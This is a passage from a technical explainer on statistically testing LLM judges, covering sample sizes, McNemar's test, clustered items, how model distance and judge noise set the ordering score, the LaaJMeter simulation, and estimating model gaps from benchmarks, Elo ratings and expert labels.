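$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,0.80 \times 0.20 + 0.75 \times 0.25\,]}{(0.80-0.75)^2} \approx 1{,}100$$

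Here 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Few teams have 1,100 suitable items, let alone 2,200.

### Comparing two judges on the same items

A team can use fewer items if both judges mark the same ones. Items that are easy or hard for every judge don't help to tell the two apart, so McNemar's test uses only the items that exactly one judge gets right. A judge is right when it ranks the stronger model's output higher, even on a reversal.

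Suppose there are 20 such items, and judge A is right on 14 of them and judge B on 6. If the judges were equally good, each item would be like a coin toss. The chance of 14 or more heads in 20 tosses is about 0.058, and doubling it to allow for an equally lopsided result in B's favour gives a *p*-value of about 0.115. That is weak evidence that A is better. A split of 15 to 5 would give 0.041. The number of items on which the judges agree does not affect the *p*-value.

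In the bank team's test, judge A scored 78% and judge B scored 69% on the same 200 items, so A was right on 18 more items. A alone might have been right on 30 items and B alone on 12, which gives a *p*-value of 0.008. If the judges' mistakes were independent, the split would be about 48 to 30, and the *p*-value would be just above 0.05. Both splits produce the same two percentages, so the team needs to keep the item-by-item results to calculate the *p*-value.

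Pairing also reduces the number of items needed. Suppose judge A is right on 80% of items and judge B on 75%, with A alone right on 10% and B alone right on 5%. The team needs about 470 items, all marked by both judges, to detect the difference. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found a similar reduction across 40 comparisons of language models, where an unpaired design needed a median of 2.15 times as many items as a paired one.

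McNemar's test needs a yes-or-no result for each item, so it suits the strict or the weak rule. With half credit, the team can subtract one judge's score from the other's on each item and calculate the standard error of the average difference.

### Items that belong together

All these calculations assume that the items are independent, and the bank's probably aren't. Its 200 blocks of COBOL might come from only ten programs. If one program relies on commands that a judge interprets incorrectly, the judge may misjudge all 20 of that program's blocks.

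A standard correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of items in each group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. With 20 blocks per program and a correlation of 0.2, the multiplier is 4.8. The 200 blocks carry about as much information as 42 independent ones, and the standard error on judge A's 78% rises from 2.9 points to 6.4. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such calculations, cites work with a larger increase, where the corrected standard errors were more than three times the uncorrected ones.

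The bootstrap makes the same correction without a formula. The team draws ten programs at random from its ten, allowing repeats, and takes all the blocks from each program it draws. It calculates the ordering score, repeats this a few thousand times and uses the middle 95% of the results as its interval. To compare two judges, it calculates the difference between their scores on each sample of ten programs.

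Items should be grouped by what they share, so several versions of one question belong together, as do the two orders of one pair. Ignoring these groups can overstate the evidence. When Villuri and colleagues pooled results from several set-ups that used the same benchmark, McNemar's test gave a *p*-value of 10<sup>−99</sup>. They warn that this is too small, because the test treats the pairs as independent, and rely instead on an interval from resampling whole set-ups.

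But ten groups are very few for a bootstrap. In Li and Ding's simulations, even a test based on a suitable statistical model had a false-positive rate of 18.2%, instead of 5%, when it resampled only 30 batches. A team with ten programs should treat its interval as a rough guide and look for more programs before adding more blocks from the ones it has.

### One pair of models is still one pair

Adding items makes the score for one pair of models more precise, but it doesn't show how the judge would do on another pair. With 10,000 independent items, a score of 80% would have a standard error of only 0.4 percentage points, but a different weak model might still make kinds of mistakes that this judge misses.

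Ayyagari's results show how much a test's outcome can depend on the choice of pair. Ayyagari listed 15 pairs of models with an expected order, based mostly on developers' own product tiers and public leaderboards. One judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, put 12 of them in that order on all ten runs. Only eight pairs came out in the expected order on every run of every judge that marked them. On three pairs, different judges favoured different models. A team that tested two judges on one of those three could reach a firm conclusion about which judge was better that the other 12 pairs might not support.

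To generalize across models, the team has to treat each pair of models as a single observation. Suppose it tests its two judges on five unrelated pairs, and A's ordering score minus B's is 9, 4, −3, 6 and 2 points. The average lead is 3.6 points, with a standard error of 2.0. With only five observations, the 95% interval runs from about −2 to 9, so A's clear lead on the first pair isn't enough to show that it would usually score higher than B.

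## How the distance between the models changes the score

The same judge gets a higher ordering score when the two models are further apart in quality. A short formula gives the size of this effect, under simple assumptions about how quality varies and how judges make mistakes.

### A formula for the ordering score

On each item, the quality difference is the true quality of the stronger model's output minus that of the weaker model's. It is positive on most items and negative on reversals. We can model these differences over many items as a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean Δ, the model distance, and standard deviation *s*, which measures how much the stronger model's lead varies from item to item.

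The judge's mark for an output is the output's true quality plus a random error. The errors have mean zero and standard deviation σ, the judge's noise. They are independent of each other and of the output's quality.

The gap between the two marks on an item is therefore the true difference plus one error minus another. The variances of independent quantities add up, so the gap has mean Δ and variance *s*² + σ² + σ². The judge places the stronger model first whenever the gap is above zero, which gives:

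$$\text{ordering score} = \Phi\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{s^2+2\sigma^2}}\right)$$

Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. It is 50% at 0, 84% at 1 and 98% at 2. An error-free judge has σ = 0, so the ceiling is:

$$\text{ceiling} = \Phi\left(\frac{\Delta}{s}\right)$$

In the earlier ten-item example, Δ was 1.2 and the differences had a standard deviation of about 1.8. The formula gives a ceiling of 75%, and counting gave 70%. This is about as close as we could expect with only ten items.

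The psychologist L. L. Thurstone developed this way of modelling comparisons in the 1920s. *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* (2025) gives the general version, in which each competitor's score has its own mean and spread. This version divides the difference between the means by the square root of the sum of the squared spreads, then applies Φ to get the chance of winning.

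The Bradley–Terry model uses a slightly different curve but gives similar answers. The main difference here is that Bradley–Terry has one number, the difference in strengths, where the formula above has a fraction made of Δ, *s* and σ. The fraction makes it easier to see the separate effects of the judge and the models.

### Two judges with the same score

Suppose that *s* is 2 and that judge A has a noise of 1 and judge B a noise of 3. For A, the bottom of the fraction is √(4 + 2), or 2.45. For B it is √(4 + 18), or 4.69. Their scores at several distances are:

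| Model distance Δ | Judge A (σ = 1) | Judge B (σ = 3) | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 66% | 58% | 69% |
| 2 | **79%** | 67% | 84% |
| 3.83 | 94% | **79%** | 97% |
| 6 | 99% | 90% | over 99% |

Judges A and B both score 79%, but A's test uses models 2 points apart and B's uses models 3.83 points apart. A is 5 points below its ceiling of 84%, while B is 18 points below its ceiling of 97%, so B loses far more points to its own errors. A team that saw only the two scores would wrongly call the judges equal.

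The loss is smaller than the number of errors because mistakes on reversals earn credit. Out of 100 items, A would choose the worse output on about 13. The stronger model did better on nine of those and the other four are reversals, so the net loss is five. B would choose the worse output on about 20, and only one of those would be a reversal. The near pair has more reversals, so more of A's errors earn credit.

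A single percentage can't separate Δ from σ because it fixes only the fraction. A score of 79% means the fraction is about 0.82. An error-free judge would produce that at a distance of 1.63, and a judge with a noise of 5 would produce it at a distance of 6. Every distance above 1.63 fits the score at some level of noise, but no smaller distance does, because in this model random errors can only pull a judge's expected score towards 50%.

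The spread, *s*, is a third unknown, and the team needs some idea of it, as well as the distance in points, to work out the ceiling. If the models are still 2 points apart but *s* is 6 instead of 2, the ceiling falls from 84% to 63%. Two translators that are good at different things can therefore have many reversals even when one is clearly better on average.

### What a second judge adds

Running both judges on the same pair of models removes part of the problem, because Δ and *s* are then the same for both. The bank team's judge A scored 78% and judge B scored 69%, which correspond to fractions of 0.77 and 0.50. The top of the fraction is the same for both, so the bottom must be about 1.56 times as large for B as for A. B is therefore the noisier judge, if the assumptions hold and the two scores are close to their true values. Even if A made no errors, B's noise would have to be about 0.84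 times *s*.

A's noise is still unknown. It is about 0.6 times *s* if the distance between the models equals *s*, and about 1.7 times *s* if the distance is twice *s*.

Adding more judges and models doesn't solve this. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, extended the Bradley–Terry model by giving each judge a sensitivity that multiplies the difference in strength between the two models being compared. They proved that verdicts alone can't determine the overall scale. If every difference in strength doubles and every judge's sensitivity halves, all the probabilities stay the same. With enough comparisons, the method can show that one judge is twice as sensitive as another, but not that either is sensitive enough. They also caution that sensitivity is relative to the ranking the method infers from the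 verdicts and doesn't measure correctness. Judges that all made the same mistake could look very sensitive.

### Marks and direct comparisons

The 2σ² in the formula comes from marking the outputs separately, which gives the judge two chances to make an error. A judge that sees the outputs side by side makes only one comparison, so a single variance replaces 2σ². *Elo-Evolve* (Zhao, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same model of noise to show that comparison gives the more accurate order if the noise in one comparison is less than √2 times the noise in one mark.

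They measured the effective noise of both methods for Qwen3-14B on creative writing that experts had scored from 1 to 5. It was 35.65 for ranking by marks, which already includes the √2 for a pair of marks, and 7.85 for direct comparison of texts one point apart. A one-point gap would then give a score of about 51% from marks and 55% from comparisons.

The noise could reach 35.65 on a five-point scale because the judge's marks barely responded to quality. When the experts' score rose by one point, the judge's average mark rose by only 0.028. The formula above assumes that marks rise point for point with quality. If they rise more slowly, the tester has to divide the noise by the rate at which they rise, so a judge with a noise of 1 whose marks rise by half a point per point of quality counts as σ = 2. Here the rate was so close to zero that 35.65 is a very rough estimate. The judge's marks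 contained almost no information about quality on this task, and its comparisons contained only a little.

### The LaaJMeter simulation

In August 2025, Amram and colleagues at IBM published a simulation that shows the same effect of distance without using the formula. LaaJMeter contains no code and no language models. It consists only of numbers that stand for the true quality of outputs and for judges' marks, so the true order is always available. The version for code translation works as follows:

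1. Create 100 virtual items and give each a true score from 0 to 30. These are the scores of the base model. Amram and colleagues drew them from the distribution of marks that one of their own judges had given to real translations.
2. Build 20 better models, one after another. Each new model's score on an item is one point higher or lower than the previous model's, and the odds make the average rise by half a point.
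3. Build 20 worse models in the same way, with the average falling by half a point each time. That makes 41 models in all.
4. Divide the items into 20 simple ones and ten groups of eight. Each group stands for programs with some feature that may confuse a judge, such as an uncommon command.
5. Create ten judges, L1 to L10. L1 does badly on one randomly chosen group, L2 on two, and so on up to L10, which does badly on all ten. Every judge does well on the simple items.
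6. Where a judge does well, its mark is the true score plus a small random error with a standard deviation of 1. Where it does badly, the error has a standard deviation of 5, and the judge also has a fixed bias that applies to the whole group.

L1 has high noise on 8 items, and L10 has it on 80. For each judge and each pair of models, the simulation counts the items on which the judge gives the better model the higher mark.

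Amram and colleagues count distance in steps, so two models at distance 4 are 2 points apart on the 30-point scale. The table shows some of their results, along with a ceiling for each distance:

| Distance in steps | Gap in points | L1 | L3 | L5 | L10 | Ceiling (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 64.8% | 62.5% | 61.6% | 57.2% | 75% |
| 4 | 2.0 | 83.2% | **79.7%** | 76.3% | 67.5% | 84% |
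| 7 | 3.5 | 90.3% | 86.9% | 83.9% | 74.4% | 93% |
| 10 | 5.0 | 94.4% | 92.2% | 88.4% | **79.9%** | 95% |

Their main finding is that L3, one of the best judges, scores about 80% at distance 4, and L10, the worst, scores about the same at distance 10. They conclude that testers should estimate the distance carefully before setting a pass mark.

The rest of the table shows how much the choice of model pair would affect which judges meet a fixed pass mark. A team that accepted only judges scoring at least 80% would reject all ten at distance 1, accept L1 and L2 at distance 4, and accept all but L10 at distance 10, where L10 would miss by 0.1 percentage points.

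Small errors in the distance between two models matter most when the models are close. L9 scores 63.4% at distance 2, slightly more than L3 scores at distance 1, so an error of half a point on a 30-point scale is enough to make a poor judge look as good as one of the best.

The percentages in the table must be averages, since a single run on 100 items can only give whole numbers. A team with one pair of models and 100 items would have a standard error of about 4 points. The team could probably tell L3 from L10 at distance 4, where they are 12 points apart, but not L3 from L5.

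### The ceiling in the simulation

Amram and colleagues don't report ceilings, so those in the last column are calculated from their design. At distance 1, the ceiling is the share of items that improve from one model to the next, which is about 75% if few scores are at 0 or 30. Even a judge that scored every output correctly could not be expected to reach 80% on that pair.

At larger distances, an item can go up and down by equal amounts and end where it started. At distance 4, an item improves overall if at least three of its four steps are upward, which happens 74% of the time, and it ends where it started 21% of the time. Giving these true ties half credit makes the ceiling 84%. Half credit is the right rule here because a noisy judge would split such items about evenly.

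L3 at distance 4 is about 5 points below the ceiling, and L10 at distance 10 is about 15 points below it. Judges A and B in the worked example had the same pattern.

The formula also comes close to the simulated scores. Each step changes an item's score by an average of 0.5 with a variance of 0.75, so at distance 10 Δ is 5 and *s*² is 7.5. L10 has two levels of noise and needs two calculations:

- On the 20 simple items, the score is Φ(5/√9.5), or 95%.
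- On the 80 difficult items, it is Φ(5/√57.5), or 75%.

The weighted average is 79%, compared with 79.9% in the simulation. For L1, L3 and L10 at distances 1, 4 and 10, the formula is between one and four points too low each time. It ignores the ends of the scale, which may account for some of the gap. (The paper writes the high noise as N(0, 5), which could mean a variance of 5 instead of a standard deviation. In that case L10 would score about 90% at distance 10, so a standard deviation fits much better.)

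The calculation for L10 left out its biases because they have no effect. In the simulation, a judge's bias on an item is the same for both models, so subtracting one mark from the other cancels it. If Amram and colleagues made every bias ten times as large, the ordering scores would stay the same. Their results therefore show that an ordering test detects noise, but not whether it detects bias.

### What holds for real judges

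Real judges also do worse when the choices are close. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had six small judges compare texts that people had already rated. One set was 200 school texts that teachers had compared for ease of reading, and the other was 200 student essays. Brocai and Becker showed each judge every pair in both orders and counted how often it chose the same text both times.

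All six judges were more consistent on far pairs than on near ones, in both sets. On the school texts, GPT-5.4-mini kept its choice on 66% of pairs in the quarter with the smallest gaps and 96% in the quarter with the largest. For Gemma 3 4B, the figures were 9% and 46%. A consistent judge can still be wrong, since it can make the same mistake twice. The gaps were also between single texts, not between the averages of two models. Brocai and Becker chose texts written by people because each text had a reliable measure of quality, which they say is not available when ranking models.

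*The Progress Illusion* (Xu, Gaur and colleagues) compared judges with people on pairs of systems of similar ability and found that every judge correlated weakly with human judgements. This is some evidence from models that the effect of distance doesn't depend on LaaJMeter's particular numbers.

Separating the judge's effect on the score from the effect of the distance between the models is a problem even when the assumptions hold. Each assumption that fails makes it harder by adding another unknown.

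Shared error is one example. The formula assumes that a judge's errors on the two outputs are independent, but both outputs are translations of the same COBOL. A judge that misunderstands the original may mark both too high or both too low, and the errors will partly cancel when the marks are compared. If the correlation between the two errors is *r*, the 2σ² in the formula becomes 2σ²(1 − *r*). With a correlation of 0.9, judge B would score 80% at a distance of 2, about the same as judge A with independent errors. It would still be bad at marking a single translation, because each of its marks is three times as noisy as judge A's. LaaJMeter's biases are the extreme case, with a correlation of 1.

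### What depends on the assumptions

In the simulation, a better judge always has a higher expected score on a given pair, but a better real judge may not, because real judges' errors may favour one of the models. If a judge favours the stronger model's style, it will mark that model too high by an average of *c*, and the top of the fraction becomes Δ + *c*. With *c* = 1, judge A's score at a distance of 2 rises from 79% to 89%, which is above the ceiling. More comparisons cannot separate style from quality, as *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proved for a Bradley–Terry model with a term for style.

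A judge may also be weak on the items where the models differ. LaaJMeter spreads improvements evenly over easy and difficult items, but a real team might release a translator that improves mainly on programs that call CICS, the IBM transaction system. A judge that knew little about CICS would miss most of the improvement and get a low score, although it might do well on other pairs of models the same distance apart.

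The steady rise down each column of the table depends on the noise staying the same as the quality gap grows. Zhao and colleagues' comparisons of creative writing don't show such a rise:

| Gap in expert score | Pairs | Correct comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 288 | 55.1% |
| 2 | 209 | 63.5% |
| 3 | 125 | 64.4% |
| 4 | 53 | 56.2% |

If the noise at a gap of 1 applied throughout, the judge would have been right about 69% of the time at a gap of 4. The last row has only 53 pairs and a standard error of up to 7 points, so chance may explain much of the shortfall. But Brocai and Becker found that every judge still reversed some choices on the farthest pairs. They suggest that judges rate some texts as similar when people consider them far apart. If so, more distance won't remove all of a judge's errors, because some come from assessing quality differently than people do.

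The ceilings also depend on how LaaJMeter builds its models. Each model is a slightly altered copy of the one before, so any two models do well and badly on mostly the same items. At distance 4, the spread *s* is only about 1.7 points. A spread this small may be realistic for successive versions of one translator. Two translators from different companies would probably differ more from item to item, so with the same average gap they would have more reversals and a lower ceiling.

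Drawing the base scores from a judge's own marks can give them a very different distribution from true quality. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) points out that on a five-point scale one judge may use all five marks while another uses only three. Zhao and colleagues' judge gave the middle mark 42% of the time. But an ordering test uses only the difference between two outputs on the same item, and LaaJMeter creates those differences separately from the base scores, so an unrealistic starting distribution would change the ordering results only by putting too many or too few items near 0 or 30. The distribution matters more for Kendall's tau, another statistic the simulation tests, because tau also depends on how the items compare with one another.

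A score is harder to interpret without the exact distance between the models. In the simulation, the tester knows which model is better and by how much. Even in REFINE, where Fandina and colleagues created the quality differences deliberately, they measured the gaps using marks from language models. Suppose a team's judge scores 80% and the team uses LaaJMeter's table to estimate how good the judge is. If the team knows that the distance is 4 or 5, the judge is probably somewhere between L2 and L5. If it knows only that the distance is between 4 and 10, the judge could be anything from L2 to L10, so the team learns very little about the judge's quality from the score.

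Another problem with reading a real judge's quality from the table is that L1 to L10 are not measurements of real judges. The simulation covers one task, and Amram and colleagues chose the noise levels and the shares of easy and difficult items from their own experience with code. Real judges vary a lot between tasks. Bavaresco (2025) tested 11 language models on JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets with human annotations, and found that their reliability depended on the property being judged, the annotators' expertise and whether a person or a model had written the text. A pass mark from LaaJMeter's table would therefore not suit a judge of medical summaries, and might not suit another judge of code.

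A team can instead calculate its own pass mark from the most noise it will accept. Suppose *s* is 2 and the team will accept noise of up to 1.5. If the models are 2 points apart, the pass mark is Φ(2/√8.5), or 75%. If they are 3 points apart, it is Φ(3/√8.5), or 85%. A judge that scored 80% would pass in the first case and fail in the second.

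## Estimating how far apart two models are

In a simulation, the distance between two models is known, but a team with two real translators has to estimate it from outside evidence. The ceiling depends only on Δ/*s*, the stronger model's average lead divided by the spread of that lead across items. Human votes give a win rate, which is already a rough estimate of the ceiling. Most other sources give a difference in average scores, so the team also has to estimate *s*.

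| Source | Unit | Main errors | Fit to the team's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Percentage points of questions answered correctly | Few questions, wrong answer keys, memorised questions | Often poor |
| Human votes | Elo points, which convert to a win rate | Few votes, voters' tastes | Poor unless people voted on similar work |
| Checkable answers on the test's own items | Percentage points, plus a count of items only one model gets right | Few items have checks, and a pass hides smaller faults | Good |
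| A small expert-labelled sample | Points on the expert's scale, with their spread | Small sample | Good |
| Another judge's marks | Points on that judge's scale | Mistakes it shares with the judge under test | Right items, doubtful marks |

### Benchmark scores

On Dau and colleagues' COBOL benchmark, GPT-4o's pass rate was 56 percentage points higher than CodeLlama 7B's. The sampling error on that gap is about 9 points either way, so the order of the two models is clear. But each translation either passes its tests or fails them, and the 56-point gap can't be converted into points on a seven-point quality scale.

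Wrong answer keys add an error that more questions won't remove. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, ran 114 models on seven benchmarks and looked for questions on which stronger models were more likely than weaker ones to miss the official answer. They flagged 874 of about 19,000 questions, and 81% of those had a wrong key or no single best answer. The stronger model loses marks on questions like these, which makes the gap look smaller than it is.

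A weaker model can outscore a stronger one if it has memorised the test questions. Apartsin and Aperstein (2026), in *CoEval*, trained a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, to memorise 200 public science questions. It scored 100% on them, against 84.5% for the much stronger GPT-4o-mini. On fresh questions, it scored 74% and GPT-4o-mini scored 81%.

### Human votes and Elo ratings

Arena (2026), the site formerly called Chatbot Arena, turns people's votes into a rating for each model. The ratings use the scale that Arpad Elo devised for chess, on which a lead of *D* points gives an expected win rate of:

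$$P = \frac{1}{1+10^{-D/400}}$$

| Elo gap | Expected win rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 53% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

This is the Bradley–Terry formula in different units, with one unit of strength equal to about 174 Elo points. The two translators whose strengths differed by 0.85 would be 148 points apart. Elo counts a draw as half a win, so the expected win rate corresponds to an ordering score with half credit for ties. Leaving ties out widens rating gaps. For example, the gap between first and fourth place is 19 points on Arena's main list and 24 on its list without ties.

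The leading models are close together. On 22 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon had a rating of 1527 and Claude Opus 5.5 had 1507, which implies a 53% win rate for Gemini. The confidence intervals were ±10 and ±6 points. If the two errors are independent, the gap is between 8 and 32 points and the win rate is between 51% and 55%.

Arena also publishes a rank spread for each model, from the best to the worst rank that the confidence intervals allow, and treats two models as tied if their spreads overlap. These two are tied by that rule because either could be third. For a team that has already chosen its two models, the gap between their ratings is a better measure, because the rank spread also depends on every other model's interval.

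The intervals account only for chance variation in which votes came in. Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes a comparison of rating systems in which Bradley–Terry ratings were accurate only when each model had a similar number of comparisons. On Arena, the number of votes per model ranges from under 1,000 to almost 195,000. Careless votes also pull a win rate towards 50%, so the ceiling is probably higher than the win rate, unless voters liked the stronger model for something other than its quality.

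### Evidence from the test's own items

Suppose 60 of the bank's 200 COBOL blocks have automated tests. Only the stronger translator passes on 20 of these, only the weaker one passes on 5, and on the other 35 both pass or both fail. The stronger translator's pass rate is then 25 percentage points higher, with a 95% interval from about 10 to 40.

If a translation that passes is always better than one that fails, the ceiling on these 60 blocks lies between 33% and 92%. The range is wide because the tests don't rank 35 of the pairs. If those pairs split in the same proportion as the rest, the ceiling is 80%, and if they split evenly, it is 63%. The blocks with tests may also be simpler than the others.

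An expert's marks are more informative because they give both Δ and *s*. Suppose an expert marks both translations of 30 blocks and finds an average lead of 2 points with a standard deviation of 2. The standard error is 2/√30, or 0.37, so Δ is probably between 1.3 and 2.7. The best estimate of the ceiling is 84%, but it could be from 74% to 91%. Marking 120 blocks would narrow that range to 79–88%.

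These ranges leave out the uncertainty in *s*. The expert's random errors increase the spread without shifting the average lead, so the calculated ceiling is slightly too low. Thirty blocks are too few to check a judge directly with much precision, but the team can reuse this estimate of the distance for every judge it tests on the pair, and can run those tests on all 200 blocks.

### A general lead on a narrow task

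A general rating averages over many tasks, using weights that someone else chose. A model that leads by 10 points on half of the tasks and trails by 2 on the other half leads by 4 overall, even though it is the worse model for a team whose work falls in the second half.

Arena's own categories show gaps changing in this way:

| Comparison | All prompts | Software and IT prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon minus Claude Opus 4.6 | +24 | +12 |
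| Claude Opus 5.5 minus Claude Opus 4.6 | +4 | −3 |

The first gap halves and the second reverses, although both changes are small enough that they could be due to chance. Arena's software category has about three million votes, but narrower categories have far fewer. In one of them, the top model had only 605 votes and an interval of ±25 points. A category closer to the team's task therefore usually gives a less precise estimate of the gap.

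A clearer reversal appears in *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a study from the AI safety programme LASR Labs and six other institutions. The study used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty from right and wrong answers. Ability and difficulty share one scale, and the chance of a right answer depends on the difference between them. MiniMax-M1 was 1.30 units ahead of DeepSeek-R1-0528 in coding (with an error of about 0.34) and 0.30 units behind it in maths (with an error of about 0.20), so either gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

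The unit on this scale has no fixed size. Land and Bikel set it by giving their 114 models an average ability of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a one-unit gap in their study may not equal a one-unit gap in another.

It is less clear how often narrow tasks depart from the general order. Apartsin and Aperstein had six models answer questions in four fields, with a panel of language models as judges. The model with the best overall average came first only in legal analysis, while GPT-4o-mini came first in clinical reasoning and fifth in maths. Kendall's tau between two fields' rankings averaged 0.19, but each field had only 25 questions, so some of the disagreement is noise. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) covers 56 subjects. Its ranking by general ability correlated at 0.958 with a ranking by average score, yet some subjects departed noticeably from the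 general order. Two general rankings can therefore agree almost perfectly even if both give the wrong order for a narrow task such as COBOL.

### Parameter counts and version numbers

Teams sometimes treat a step in size or version number as a unit of distance. The abilities measured in the LASR Labs study show how uneven these steps are:

| Step | Science | Coding | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
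| gpt-oss-20b to gpt-oss-120b | +0.55 | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| GLM-4.5 to GLM-4.7 | +0.08 | +0.24 | +0.07 |
| GLM-4.7 to GLM-5.1 | +0.19 | +1.14 | +1.38 |
| GLM-5.1 to GLM-5.2 | +0.18 | −0.21 | −0.39 |

The errors on these differences are roughly 0.2 in science, 0.4 in coding and 0.5 to 0.6 in cybersecurity, so the three negative steps may be due to chance. The step from GLM-4.7 to GLM-5.1 is too large to be chance, and in coding it was nearly five times as large as the step before it.

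Developers choose version numbers, and a new number doesn't correspond to any fixed amount of improvement. A model's quality depends on its training data and method as well as its size. Qwen3.6-27B has 27 billion parameters and Nemotron 3 Ultra has 550 billion, but they were about level in science and coding.

### Measuring the distance with another judge

A second judge can mark every item at little cost, and its marks sometimes measure the gap well. Apartsin and Aperstein checked the marks of a three-judge panel against known answers to 191 science questions. The panel put GPT-4o-mini 12.0 points ahead of Llama 3.2 3B, against a true gap of 13.7. But such questions are easy to mark for a judge that knows the right answer. On summaries, the panel's marks correlated at only 0.23 with an automatic comparison against reference texts.

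The method is circular if the second judge makes the same mistakes as the judge under test, because those mistakes can lower both the score and the distance used to interpret it. Suppose the stronger translator is 2 points better, with *s* = 2, and half of its lead comes from handling CICS calls correctly. If neither judge can detect errors in CICS calls, both measure an average lead of 1 point. If the judge under test otherwise has a noise of 1, it scores 66%. That is the expected score for a noise of 1 at the second judge's estimated distance of 1, so the team concludes that its judge is good. At the true distance of 2, the same score would imply a noise of about 3.2.

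More judges don't necessarily help. Apartsin and Aperstein tried weighting each judge by its agreement with the rest of the panel. Six judges that marked at random did no harm when added to four competent ones, because random marks don't agree with one another, but adding five that shared a systematic error reversed the ranking.

A team with no other source can at least choose a second judge from a different developer and give it information the first one lacks, such as test results. Even a few expert labels would help show whether the second judge's estimate is badly wrong.

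### Placing new models with a calibrated judge

An ordering test measures a judge using models a known distance apart in ability. The LASR Labs study did the reverse, using a judge to measure how far new models were from older ones of known ability. The researchers wanted to compare models once a benchmark is saturated, meaning the best models all score too close to full marks for the scores to separate them.

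They applied the method to past releases, so that they could check the answers:

1. They grouped models by the half-year of their release. Models from one half-year served as references, and the eight from the next were the targets.
2. They counted a question as saturated if the three strongest references had all answered it correctly. The remaining, harder questions measured every model's true ability.
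3. They gave a judge two models' full responses to the same saturated question, both with the right answer, and asked which came from the more capable model. Each pair appeared in both orders.
4. They used comparisons between references to find out how strongly the judge's preferences responded to a gap in ability.
5. They used comparisons between references and targets to place each target on the scale.

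For step 4, they fitted a straight line on each benchmark:

$$\log\frac{\text{wins}+1}{\text{losses}+1} = k\,(\theta_r-\theta_{r'})$$

The left side is the log-odds that the judge prefers reference *r* to reference *r′*, with 1 added to each count to avoid infinite values. The θs are the two models' known abilities. The slope *k* is the judge's sensitivity, as in Xu, Tan and colleagues' method. Here the references' known abilities set the scale, which verdicts alone couldn't do in that method.

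Suppose *k* is 0.8 and the judge prefers a new model to a reference with ability 0.5 in 75 comparisons out of 100. After adding one to each count, the log-odds are log(76/26), or 1.07. Dividing by 0.8 gives a gap of 1.34, which puts the new model at 1.84. The researchers averaged such estimates over all references and benchmarks, giving more weight to benchmarks where the line fitted well. They also pulled the result towards the references' average, in proportion to how uncertain the result was.

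Over 16 target models from late 2025 and early 2026, the mean squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that gave every target the reference models' average ability. When the judge scored one response at a time from 1 to 10, the error was 1.01. The baseline is weak because it assumes no progress from one half-year to the next. An error of 0.26 means a typical miss of about half a unit, which is nearly the whole gap between gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b in science. The method can therefore order models that are far apart, but it will often misorder models that are close in ability.

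### When the calibration broke

The method failed on the first wave of reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. The references for early 2025 were all older models that didn't do this. In maths, the mean squared error was 0.24 for the three new models without reasoning and 6.20 for the five with it. The judge placed all five between 2.1 and 3.0 units too low. Across all eight models, it did worse than the baseline.

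Hiding the reasoning from the judge reduced the error only to 3.37, so the extra text was only part of the problem. The relation between how a response looked and the ability of the model that wrote it had changed, so the slope fitted to older models no longer applied.

One published example suggests that relation can be fragile. On a physics question, a judge preferred GLM-5.2's answer because it included a full derivation, but missed a false statement in the derivation. A judge that rewards answers for looking rigorous will place models correctly only as long as better models write more rigorous-looking answers.

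More data wouldn't necessarily have helped. In at least one case, maths in early 2026, the judge's estimates got worse as it saw more questions. Calibration can also fail to carry over from one task to another. Predictions of coding ability had 18 times the error when they were based on comparisons of maths responses rather than coding responses, although predictions of maths ability were about equally accurate with either.

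A team that calibrates a judge on old translators should therefore repeat the calibration when a new translator works differently, for example if it compiles and corrects its own Java. How well the calibration fits the old translators doesn't show whether it will fit the new one. The researchers discovered the failure only because they had harder questions with known answers.

### Carrying the uncertainty through

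Suppose a judge scores 75% and the team puts the distance at 5 of LaaJMeter's steps, plus or minus 1. In Amram and colleagues' results, the simulated judges closest to 75% at each distance are:

| Distance in steps | Just above 75% | Just below 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | L5 (76.3%) | L6 (74.1%) |
| 5 | L7 (75.8%) | L8 (73.9%) |
| 6 | L9 (75.7%) | L10 (71.8%) |

The judge could be anything from about L5, which is unreliable on 40 items out of 100, to L9, which is unreliable on 72.

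The score also has sampling error. With 100 items, a 95% interval around 75% runs from about 66% to 84%. Even if the distance is known to be 4, all ten judges fall inside that interval, so the team can't rule out any of them. With 1,000 items, the interval narrows to 72% to 78%, and the judge could be anything from L4 to L9. Nearly all of that remaining range comes from uncertainty about the distance, so past 1,000 items the team would learn more from a better estimate of the distance than from more items.

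A team can do the same calculation with its own figures by solving the formula for the judge's noise:

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{(\Delta/z)^2 - s^2}{2}}$$

Here *z* is the value for which Φ(*z*) equals the ordering score, or 0.674 for a score of 75%. With the expert's estimates of Δ = 2 and *s* = 2, the noise is about 1.5. At the top of the expert's range, Δ = 2.7, it is 2.5. At the bottom, Δ = 1.3, the formula has no solution, because the judge's score of 75% is above the ceiling of 74%. The judge's noise could therefore be anywhere from zero to 2.5. To include every source of error, the team can draw Δ, *s* and the score at random from their likely ranges a few thousand times and see how much the resulting noise estimates vary.

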